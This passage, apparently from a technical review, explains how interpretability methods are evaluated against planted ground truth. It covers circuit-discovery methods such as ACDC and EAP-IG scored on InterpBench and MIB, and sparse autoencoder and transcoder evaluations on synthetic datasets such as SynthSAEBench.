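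A single run of ACDC gives one circuit and no ranking of edges, so testers repeat it with many thresholds. A high threshold keeps only the edges with the largest effects, and a low one keeps nearly every edge.

Subnetwork probing (SP) instead learns a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each component that controls how much of its activation to keep. Training minimises

$$\text{(change in the output)} + \lambda \times \text{(total size of the mask)}.$$

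Raising $\lambda$ makes the circuit smaller, so testers vary it much as they vary ACDC's threshold. Node-level SP has one mask value per component, and edge-level SP has one per edge.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids testing edges one at a time. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it estimates the effect of corruption as

$$(a_u - a'_u)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v},$$

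where $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and corrupted prompts, $a_v$ is the input of $v$, and $m$ is a measure of the network's answer. The gradient gives the slope of $m$ at the normal activations. If corruption changes $u$'s output by 2 in a direction where the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. A few runs of the network are enough to score every edge, whereas exact testing needs a separate run for each one.

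The estimate fails when the slope at the normal activations is misleading. In the planted OR gate described earlier, for example, EAP gives both heads a score of zero.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and normal activations. If the outputs of the two heads in the OR gate move together from 0 to 1, the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so each head gets a score of about ½. One version of EAP-IG interpolates the activations of each layer separately. Another version, which needs less compute, interpolates only the network's input and computes the later activations from it.

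### Scoring a ranking against the planted circuit

Suppose the planted circuit in the six-edge network runs from the input to the head, then to the MLP, then to the output. A method gives the edges the scores below. For each row, the last two columns show what the proposed circuit contains if it includes that edge and every edge above it.

| Edge | Score | Planted? | Planted edges included | Other edges included |
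|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input → head | 0.90 | Yes | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| MLP → output | 0.70 | Yes | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Head → output | 0.40 | No | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Head → MLP | 0.30 | Yes | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Input → MLP | 0.10 | No | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Input → output | 0.02 | No | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The ROC curve plots the share of planted edges included (the true positive rate) against the share of other edges included (the false positive rate). Here its height is 2/3 until the false positive rate reaches 1/3, and 1 after that. The area under the curve is therefore

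$$\tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = \tfrac89 \approx 0.89.$$

This area is also the chance that a randomly chosen planted edge ranks above a randomly chosen other edge. Only one of the nine such pairs is in the wrong order, with "head → output" ranked above "head → MLP". A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing averages 0.5.

A high area under the ROC curve doesn't guarantee a usable circuit. In the example, no cut-off returns exactly the planted edges, and the top two edges don't even form a path from input to output. The problem gets worse when the circuit is a small part of the network. Suppose 10 of 1,000 edges are planted and a method ranks 20 wrong edges above all of them. The area is still 0.98, but the ten highest-scoring edges are all wrong.

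### The InterpBench comparison

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues ran the first large comparison of this kind, testing five methods on InterpBench, a set of 16 models with planted circuits. Earlier comparisons relied mostly on a few circuits found by hand, and ACDC and SP had performed about equally well on those. On InterpBench, ACDC clearly outperformed node-level SP.

| ACDC compared with | Chance that ACDC has the higher score | p-value |
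|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Node-level SP | 0.742 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 |
| Edge-level SP | 0.541 | 0.028 |

The middle column gives the effect size, which is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC result is better than a randomly chosen result from the other method. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and Gupta and colleagues call values above 0.71 large. ACDC's lead over edge-level SP is tiny despite the low p-value. Gupta and colleagues name a test that treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, but their published p-values match a paired test, which compares the methods on each model and can detect small, consistent differences. The five methods also make ten pairs, so one p-value of 0.028 is not strong evidence.

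EAP-IG did much better than plain EAP and was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is as good as ACDC on these tasks, but this is slightly too strong, because a p-value of 0.099 from 16 models doesn't rule out a real difference. On a model that checks whether each token's length is odd or even, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and the reason is unknown.

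Part of ACDC's lead may come from the planted models' unusually small gradients, which put EAP and SP at a disadvantage. The small gradients probably hurt EAP-IG less because it also measures gradients closer to the corrupted activations, where the network's output is less certain. ACDC and SP also used a different measure of output change from EAP and EAP-IG, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of the search procedure.

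Node-level SP was also at a disadvantage because Gupta and colleagues scored it on edges, counting an edge as included if SP had kept the components at both ends. In the six-edge example, a node-level method that correctly keeps both the head and the MLP would get credit for the three planted edges but be penalized for the other three. Edge-level SP doesn't have this problem, and its results were much closer to ACDC's.

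### Later methods

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests CircuitLasso on the same 16 models and on the InterpBench model for indirect object identification. CircuitLasso records activations on many inputs, without making any interventions. It then predicts each component's activation from those of earlier components, using a linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. The remaining coefficients become edges, directed from earlier components to later ones.

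Yin and colleagues scored the result by structural Hamming distance, the number of edges one must add or delete to get the planted circuit. In the six-edge example, the top four edges are at a distance of 1.

| Method | Average distance from the planted circuit | Average running time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | 3.7 times the linear version's |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
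| CircuitLasso, linear version | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

The method comes surprisingly close to EAP-IG for one based only on correlations, since two activations can vary together without either affecting the other. But the distance is a lenient measure for small circuits, because a method that returned no edges would be at a distance equal to the size of the planted circuit. Missed edges made up 81% of the linear version's errors. Yin and colleagues report comparable accuracy with less computation and do not claim statistical equivalence.

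Other recent methods are still tested on circuits people found by hand. *IBCircuit* (2026) compares its method with ACDC, SP and attribution patching on two such circuits in GPT-2. The method did best on indirect object identification but fell behind ACDC on Greater-Than, where the model must complete a date range with a later year. The paper suggests that Greater-Than is harder to learn from because many answers are correct. With a planted circuit, researchers could also rule out an error in the reference circuit. Gupta and colleagues found such an error in the published circuit for indirect object identification. Resampling GPT-2's first MLP block changed the answer on 99.9% of sentences, yet the version of the circuit used to score ACDC omits that block, so correctly reporting it would lower a method's score.

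### How MIB uses a planted model

*MIB* compares circuit-discovery methods mainly on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Without an answer key for these models, it measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

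Here $m$ is the difference between the scores of the correct answer and an alternative, $N$ is the whole network, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. The benchmark then calculates two areas, with $C_k$ as the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher the better a circuit does the task, even when the circuit outperforms the whole network. A method can raise CPR by leaving out components that push towards the wrong answer. CMD (circuit-model distance) increases with any departure from the network's behaviour, so zero is best.

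Neither area shows whether a circuit contains every relevant component, so *MIB* adds one planted model, a six-layer transformer for indirect object identification built with InterpBench's method. *MIB* scores this model's edges by the area under the ROC curve. The table compares these scores with CMD for the same task on two ordinary models. The methods use resample ablation unless the table lists another kind.

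| Method | Planted model, area under ROC curve (higher is better) | GPT-2, CMD (lower is better) | Gemma-2 2B, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
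| Exact test of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | Too slow to run |

The methods rank differently on the planted model than on GPT-2 and Gemma-2. EAP with mean ablation ranks second on the planted model but is much less faithful than plain EAP on GPT-2 and Gemma-2. Information flow routes, which measures how similar the vectors at the two ends of an edge are without intervening on the model, matches one version of EAP-IG on the planted model but does no better than random scores on Gemma-2. Plain EAP also does reasonably well on this planted model, although it was the weakest method in Gupta and colleagues' comparison.

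Exact testing gave the strangest result. Its score of 0.28 means that it usually ranked planted edges below the others, even though it measures each edge's effect directly. *MIB* suggests that it used too few examples because it runs slowly, or that testing edges one at a time poorly predicts the effect of removing many together. Neither reason obviously explains a score so far below chance.

Because there is only one planted model, these differences could be specific to it. The faithfulness scores also come from other networks, so the table cannot show whether faithfulness ranks circuits wrongly or the planted model is unrepresentative.

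MIB also has a public leaderboard. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a competition that used the benchmark.

### When faithfulness favours the worse circuit

Researchers use faithfulness both to guide the search for a circuit and to judge the result. If faithfulness ranks circuits wrongly, a better search won't help. Geng and colleagues tested whether it ranks them correctly on ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks in ordinary language models: indirect object identification, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation, and completing acronyms.

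They compared circuits of equal size. Faithfulness, $F$, was the similarity between the circuit's and the whole model's output probabilities on 100 prompts, measured as a negative KL divergence. Their yardstick, $Q$, was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the whole model on 100 other prompts, always with resample ablation. (For Greater-Than, they counted any later year as correct.) If $B$ is the better circuit of a pair and $W$ the worse, faithfulness misranks the pair when

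$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

Geng and colleagues first made circuits by hand, replacing between one component and 75% of the components in a reference circuit with components from outside it. The reference was the planted circuit or, for the language models, the published one. They then repeated the comparison on circuits from ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and edge-level SP, pairing circuits found by the same method. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for each kind of ablation used to measure $F$. The rates for edited circuits are calculated from the published counts.

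| Circuits compared | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited circuits, language models | 5.7% | 15.5% | 32.1% |
| Edited circuits, InterpBench | 3.1% | 6.0% | 33.2% |
| Discovered circuits, language models | 18.0% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| Discovered circuits, InterpBench | 8.7% | 12.0% | 28.9% |

The 18.0% in this table is the rate across all methods. The rates for individual methods ran from 13.2% for edge-level SP to 24.4% for EAP-IG, which is the range given at the beginning. Two other common measures of faithfulness, based on differences in scores or probabilities, gave similar rates.

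A measure can rank the planted circuit above edited circuits and still rank the edited circuits badly against each other. In a model that scales a list of numbers by its largest element, faithfulness never ranked an edited circuit above a better planted one. But it misranked 4.5% of pairs of edited circuits with resample ablation and 18.2% with zero ablation. A search chooses between imperfect circuits at many steps, so these errors could lead it to the wrong circuit.

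Most of the errors with resample ablation are small. When two discovered circuits in a language model were misranked, the favoured one matched the model's answer 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points less often on average, depending on the discovery method. With 100 test prompts, that is one or two prompts, and another sample might reverse some of these pairs. Circuits found by a method like EAP-IG are often almost equally good, which also makes them hard to rank. Geng and colleagues counted how often all three measures preferred a circuit at least five points worse. Over all types of ablation, this happened in 144 of 15,948 comparisons (0.9%) of discovered circuits in language models, and in 0.3% of those on InterpBench.

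Zero ablation causes much larger errors. It misranked 53.4% of the Greater-Than pairs among edited circuits, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher were 25.5 points worse on average.

### Restoring the original signals

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may therefore score high because it tolerates the replacements well, not because it contains more of the real mechanism.

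To test this explanation, they selected 100 misranked pairs, half from InterpBench and half from language models. Each pair differed in $Q$ by at least half a percentage point and was misranked on both sets of prompts. They kept the circuits fixed but restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, restoring between 5% and 80% of the groups of signals. A selection succeeded only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts.

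This reversed 96 of the 100 misrankings, including 49 of the 50 that had occurred with resample ablation. Large restorations are weak evidence because they make both circuits behave more like the whole network. The smallest restorations are more convincing, and in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the groups, typically the signals into a single component, was enough to reverse the misranking.

With 50 attempts per pair, some successes may be luck, although requiring them to work on both sets of prompts makes this less likely. The result is also weaker evidence of context distortion if the same search could easily reverse correct rankings. Geng and colleagues present restoration only as a diagnosis and do not recommend it for scoring circuits, because the restored signals can supply information that the circuit would not compute itself.

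### Agreement as a yardstick

$Q$ is itself a score under resample ablation. It doesn't measure overlap with the planted mechanism, even on InterpBench, where that mechanism is known. Geng and colleagues chose it because different circuits can produce the same behaviour, as with the redundant inputs of an OR gate, and measuring overlap would penalise correct alternatives.

They also checked that $Q$ falls when a circuit loses parts of the reference. The planted circuits matched their models on 97.3% to 100% of answers. For indirect object identification in GPT-2, agreement fell from 99% for the published circuit to 66% after they replaced a fifth of its edges, and to 48% after they replaced three quarters. On average, $Q$ therefore falls as overlap with the reference falls, but this doesn't show that it ranks every pair correctly.

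On some tasks, faithfulness ranks other circuits above the planted one. In a model that returns the last element of a list, the planted circuit matched the model's answers 97.3% of the time, while circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG averaged 99.8%. Either the planted circuit leaves out something the network uses, or the EAP-IG circuits are more robust to ablation. Geng and colleagues accept that a circuit can match the outputs without being the real mechanism, and claim only that faithfulness misranks circuits by their behaviour.

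The definition of $Q$ also affects the comparison between types of ablation. Faithfulness under resample ablation has an advantage because $Q$ uses the same intervention. If $Q$ had used zero ablation, faithfulness under zero ablation would probably have looked better. The errors under resample ablation come from the change of prompts and from the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers, since the interventions are the same. A small change in probability can reverse a close decision, while a larger change may leave the answer the same when the decision isn't close.

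With a planted model, testers could compare faithfulness scores directly with the mechanism instead of with another score. They could count how much of the planted mechanism each circuit contains, using an answer key that accepts equivalent circuits, and check whether ranking the circuits by faithfulness gives the same order.

### Practical pitfalls

Converting a circuit of components into a circuit of edges can greatly change the ground truth. For one InterpBench task, the published diagram has 30 edges, but Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each component, which gives 587. A method that returned exactly the original 30 would miss 95% of the larger set. Geng and colleagues left out the InterpBench model of indirect object identification because their conversion did not work for it.

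Discovery methods usually treat the parts of an attention head separately, but InterpBench's ground truth covers only whole heads. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted a head as found if a method had found any of its parts. Merging the parts this way can hide mistakes, because a method can get full credit for a head without showing how the head contributes.

Scoring by the area under the ROC curve avoids choosing a threshold, but someone studying an ordinary network has to choose one without knowing the true circuit. Other settings also affect the results. Makou and colleagues describe an earlier study of indirect object identification in which each combination of corruption and output measure yielded a different, incomplete set of the known attention heads. A fair test would fix the threshold and other settings using some models with planted circuits, then score the method on new ones.

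Comparing circuits of different sizes favours the larger ones, which usually preserve more of the network's behaviour. Geng and colleagues avoided this by giving every method the exact size of the reference circuit, which wouldn't be known for an ordinary network. *MIB* averages over many sizes instead, but its formulas give equal weight to equal ranges of $k$. Circuits with more than half of the network's edges therefore account for half of the score, and those with less than 5% account for a twentieth. A researcher who wants a circuit small enough to understand should check the faithfulness of small circuits separately.

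Even 16 models can be too few to separate good methods. Yin and colleagues found that CircuitLasso and EAP-IG had the same average distance on 11 of the 16 main InterpBench models, so only five models distinguish the two methods. If one method had won on all five, a sign test, which counts only wins and losses, would still give a p-value of 0.06. Repeating the runs on the same models doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks. The 69 models that Gupta and colleagues added later would help, although many of them contain little more than a single planted lookup table.

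## Testing feature-learning methods

The output of a feature-learning method is harder to score than that of a circuit-discovery method, which is a list of components that a tester can mark right or wrong. A feature-learning method returns thousands of latents in arbitrary order, and most of their directions are slightly wrong. The tester has to decide which latent corresponds to which planted feature and how close a match must be, then check whether the latent is active on the right samples.

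### Scoring the directions

Suppose the planted directions $d_1, \dots, d_N$ and the learned directions $w_1, \dots, w_L$ all have length 1, so that $d_i^\top w_j$ is the cosine of the angle between two of them. The mean best cosine similarity finds the closest latent for each planted feature and averages the results:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \, d_i^\top w_j.$$

Under this score, one latent can be the best match for several features. One-to-one matched similarity prevents this by pairing each latent with at most one feature. It uses the pairing with the highest total similarity and averages over the pairs. The two scores can differ considerably, as in this example with three latents and three planted features:

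| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Latent 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Latent 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The highest values in the columns are 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4, so the mean best cosine similarity is 0.72. But two of these values come from latent 1. If each latent can be matched only once, the best pairing gives 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4, and the mean falls to 0.53.

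Uniqueness is the number of different features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. It is low when many latents duplicate one another. In the example it is 1, the maximum, because each latent has a different best match, even though latent 2 barely resembles its match. Uniqueness is therefore useful only alongside a similarity score.

A middling average cosine similarity is hard to interpret. A latent halfway between two perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so a dictionary made entirely of such blends would average 0.71 without containing a single planted feature. A dictionary with many exact matches and many misses could have the same average. Reporting how many features have a match above some threshold, such as 0.8 or 0.9, helps distinguish these cases.

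The scores also have different chance levels. If a dictionary contains 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the figure is about 0.13. A score of 0.4 would be close to chance in the smaller space but well above it in the larger one.

### Scoring when a latent is active

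To score activity, the tester treats each latent as a detector for its best-matching feature. Suppose a feature is active in 100 of 10,000 samples, and its latent is active in 120, including 80 of the right ones. The latent's precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and its recall is 80/100, or 0.8. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.73.$$

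Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because this latent is right on 99.4% of samples, but a latent that was never active would be right on 99%.

A sparse autoencoder latent can match a feature's direction almost exactly and still never activate when that feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy network to compress 32 sparse features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them and dropped the rest. Bal then trained a sparse autoencoder with 128 latents, four of them active at a time. Each of the 22 features had a latent with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.9. But when Bal presented each feature on its own in 500 samples, the latents matched to two features never activated, although their cosines were above 0.999.

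The network had stored each of these two features in the opposite direction to another feature. The autoencoder learned one latent for each such pair, and because latent strengths can't be negative, the latent responded to only one member. Ignoring the sign of the cosine made the latent look like a perfect match for both. In a second autoencoder, with 13 latents active at a time, 3 of 18 matched latents were never active. Testers can catch this problem by keeping the sign, or by presenting each planted feature alone and checking that its latent responds.

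An autoencoder can also get the strengths of its latents wrong. Bal compared an autoencoder that penalises total latent strength with one that keeps only the four strongest latents. Bal then kept the same latents active but adjusted their strengths to improve the reconstruction. This raised the strengths by 22.5% on average in the first autoencoder and hardly changed them in the second. The penalty had made the first autoencoder underestimate how strongly features were present. Neither a cosine nor an F1 score would reveal this error.

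### Good reconstruction without the planted features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means an autoencoder has found the planted features. They used two versions of the dataset described earlier, with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and about 20 active features per sample. In the first version, every feature was active in 0.625% of samples. In the second, the rates ranged from about 0.0003% to 6.3%, to reflect that some features in real models are much more common than others.

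They trained four types of autoencoder:

- TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each sample and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK fixes only the average number over a batch of samples, so some samples can have more active latents than others.
- JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent and sets it to zero below that threshold.
- Matryoshka arranges its latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. This encourages the smallest group to learn common, general features.

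Each autoencoder started with the right size (3,200 latents) and target sparsity (20 active at a time). The features were also independent, without the hierarchy that makes the planted dictionary a poor solution to the usual training objective.

Explained variance measures how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. It is 0 if the autoencoder always returns the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. When the features differed in frequency, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the planted features while the other three found 7% to 9%.

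The features they found were almost all common ones, which partly explains the good reconstruction. Given the range of frequencies, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% produce about 99%. TopK's dictionary may therefore have covered nearly all the feature activity in a typical sample, even though it missed most of the features. Researchers looking for rare features, such as one for a dangerous but unusual topic, would still miss the ones they need.

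When features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of them. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Differences in frequency can't explain these failures. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information for an ordinary autoencoder to recover them.

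TopK's large advantage over BatchTopK is surprising, since the two differ only in whether the limit applies to each sample or to the average. The actual number of active features varies across samples with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so TopK's fixed 20 is usually wrong. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the stricter limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they didn't test this directly. They also suspect that the advantage is specific to their simple data, because TopK did not stand out in their experiments on language models.

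### Random components in real autoencoders

There is no list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used a different control. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, then trained others with part of the autoencoder left random. If a benchmark measures how well an autoencoder has learned features, the partly random ones should score much lower than the fully trained ones.

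One control fixed the decoder, which contains the latents' directions, at random values. Another fixed the encoder weights that determine what each latent responds to. A third let the decoder directions move during training but required them to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders on Gemma. The probing test measures how accurately a single latent identifies a concept such as the language of a text, where chance accuracy is 0.5. The editing test transfers latent values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan while still answering that people there speak French.

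| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder stays near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also measured how well a language model could describe the latents. The fully trained autoencoder scored 0.90, and the one whose decoder stayed near its random start scored 0.88.

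The conclusion that random controls match trained autoencoders holds only if the autoencoders are compared, on each test, with whichever control did best on that test. No single control came close to them on every test. Across models and layers, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, with three training runs of each. The differences were often small, though, and a benchmark on which a random decoder scores 0.69 and a trained one 0.72 provides little evidence of feature learning.

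The control that stays near its random start is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to reach a given feature direction exactly is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent can still move partway. If $r$ is its random start and $f$ is a feature direction perpendicular to it, then

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. The encoder has no constraint at all, so it can learn to detect the feature accurately. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with a feature, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. These small declines support their view that the tests depend little on whether the directions are right.

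### Results on SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of autoencoder on SynthSAEBench, the larger dataset with correlated and hierarchical features: BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka, the standard autoencoder with a penalty on total latent strength, and one that uses matching pursuit to choose latents one at a time. They trained each type with between 15 and 45 active latents on average, five times per setting.

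Matryoshka autoencoders had the best F1 score, about 0.88, and the best one-to-one matched similarity, although their reconstruction was poor. The classifiers trained on the true labels had an F1 score of 0.974.

Changing the number of active latents did not close the gap. With more active latents, the autoencoders missed fewer occurrences of each feature but produced more false positives. F1 is also averaged over latents, so it excludes planted features that have no latent, at least three quarters of the total in this test.

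Matching pursuit produced the best reconstructions but did poorly on both similarity and F1. It works like the orthogonal matching pursuit described earlier, but instead of refitting all the strengths at each step, it only subtracts the contribution of the newest latent $w$ from what remains of the activation, $r_t$:

$$r_{t+1} = r_t - (w^\top r_t)\,w.$$

An ordinary encoder chooses all its latents from the original activation, while matching pursuit chooses each latent based on what remains after subtracting the earlier ones. This helps reconstruction but can select latents for the wrong features. Suppose a planted feature has strength 1 and the closest latent has a cosine of 0.95 with it. Subtracting that latent's contribution leaves a remainder of length 0.31. The next step may remove part of this remainder using a latent for an unrelated feature that happens to point in a similar direction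 to the remainder.

To test whether overlap between features was responsible, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256 with the number of features fixed. As the features overlapped more, the other types reconstructed the activations less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed them better, but its similarity and F1 scores fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between directions instead of learning the features.

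This seems to conflict with the experiment by Nelson and colleagues described earlier, where a similar greedy procedure made the codes from two training runs agree much more closely. However, they applied the procedure only after ordinary autoencoders had learned the dictionaries. A flexible encoder can make good use of accurate directions, but using one during training may reduce the pressure to learn them.

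Other variations mostly did not change the ranking. With a deeper hierarchy, Matryoshka still had the best similarity and F1 scores, and matching pursuit still reconstructed best. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction for most types but slightly lowered F1, probably because one latent can represent a mixture of features that often occur together. When the features' strengths varied widely, the standard autoencoder had the best similarity score, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain.

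The ranking varies more between studies. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka came last. With a target of 100 active latents, its mean best cosine similarity was 0.375, against 0.825 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not included TopK, and they had modified Matryoshka's training to reduce the number of dead latents. The two studies also used different scores and training settings.

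The dictionaries may also have differed in size. A single latent can average a cosine of at most 0.5 with four perpendicular features, so an autoencoder with one latent for every four nearly perpendicular features could not average 0.825 over all the features. Korznikov and colleagues therefore either used a much larger dictionary or averaged over latents instead of features. A published ranking on a planted dataset thus applies only to the training recipe and score used.

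### Transcoders and the Sparse Transformer

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input. Each latent has an input direction, which determines when it is active, and an output direction, which it adds to the prediction. An autoencoder trained on the same block receives only the output and learns to reconstruct it.

The Sparse Transformer, the small language model with eight active neurons per MLP block, allows a direct comparison because every neuron's input and output directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained both methods on the third of its five layers. They gave each method 8,192 latents, matching the number of neurons, and allowed eight to be active at a time.

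The transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the autoencoder's. Its mean best cosine similarity to the neurons' output directions was 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder. If the neurons' directions were random, chance would give about 0.23. The transcoder kept its advantage when the researchers changed the method of enforcing sparsity or the number of active latents:

| Sparsity rule | Transcoder | Sparse autoencoder |
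|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.559 | 0.365 |

Repeated training runs gave almost identical scores. About 3.5% of the model's neurons are practically never active, so no method could learn them from the data. But these neurons are far too few to explain the gap.

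Korznikov and colleagues argue that the transcoder succeeds because its task is harder. It must learn how the block transforms its input, while the autoencoder is given the output it has to rebuild. An autoencoder can use any directions that rebuild the output, but a transcoder's latents must also activate under the right conditions.

However, the transcoder also has more useful information than the autoencoder. It receives the block's input, which determines which neurons are active. With the TopK rule, it also has exactly the same form as the block, so it could in principle copy the block perfectly. The autoencoder has to infer from 256 output numbers which eight of 8,192 neurons produced them. If the output directions were random, the decoding formula would put the limit at about 37 active neurons. Identifying eight should therefore be feasible for a good decoder, but a one-step encoder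 may not manage it.

The results with the other sparsity rules show that the transcoder doesn't need to match the block exactly, but every version has one sparse layer between two matrices, like the block. The experiment gives good evidence that giving a method a block's input helps it find the block's neurons. It doesn't test whether transcoders would keep their advantage on features of the residual stream, which combines the outputs of many blocks.

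The transcoder's success was also partial. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and the transcoder's average similarity to the neurons' input directions was lower, at 0.564. Without the distribution of individual scores, it isn't clear whether the transcoder found some neurons exactly and missed others or came only moderately close to most of them.

### Testing the benchmarks

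Planted data can also show whether the benchmarks for ordinary language models measure what they should. SAEBench is the most widely used suite for sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) checks several of its tests by building versions of them for SynthSAEBench, where the quality of each autoencoder is known.

Sparse probing trains a simple classifier for a concept using only a few latents. On the planted data, the concept was a feature, such as number 1,347, or a combination of two or three features. The two other tests remove latents:

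- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example where all the doctors are men. It removes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

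Chanin trained 35 autoencoders of five types and added four controls. One control was an oracle that contained the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and returned their exact strengths. The other three were deliberately bad, two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder directions. A valid benchmark should rank the oracle above every trained autoencoder.

The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking of the autoencoders and their ranking by one-to-one matched similarity. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The last column gives the correlation for rarer features that the autoencoders supposedly had no room to learn, so it should be close to zero.

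| Test | Latents used or removed | Features the autoencoder should learn | Rarer features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 1 | +0.70 | +0.01 |
| Sparse probing | 4 | +0.76 | +0.23 |
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.49 | +0.19 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | +0.60 | +0.71 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | Not tested |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | Not tested |

Sparse probing did best, but with 16 latents almost every trained autoencoder scored above 99% accuracy on single features, even though their matched similarity ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing could therefore detect a poor autoencoder but had trouble ranking good ones.

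At the usual setting of 10 latents, TPP did not correlate with matched similarity. It correlated more strongly with quality on the rarer features, which suggests that it responds to mixtures of features. This comparison depends on Chanin's assumption that an autoencoder with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features. If the autoencoders had learned some rarer ones instead, a positive correlation in the last column would be less surprising, but that would not explain the lack of correlation in the main test.

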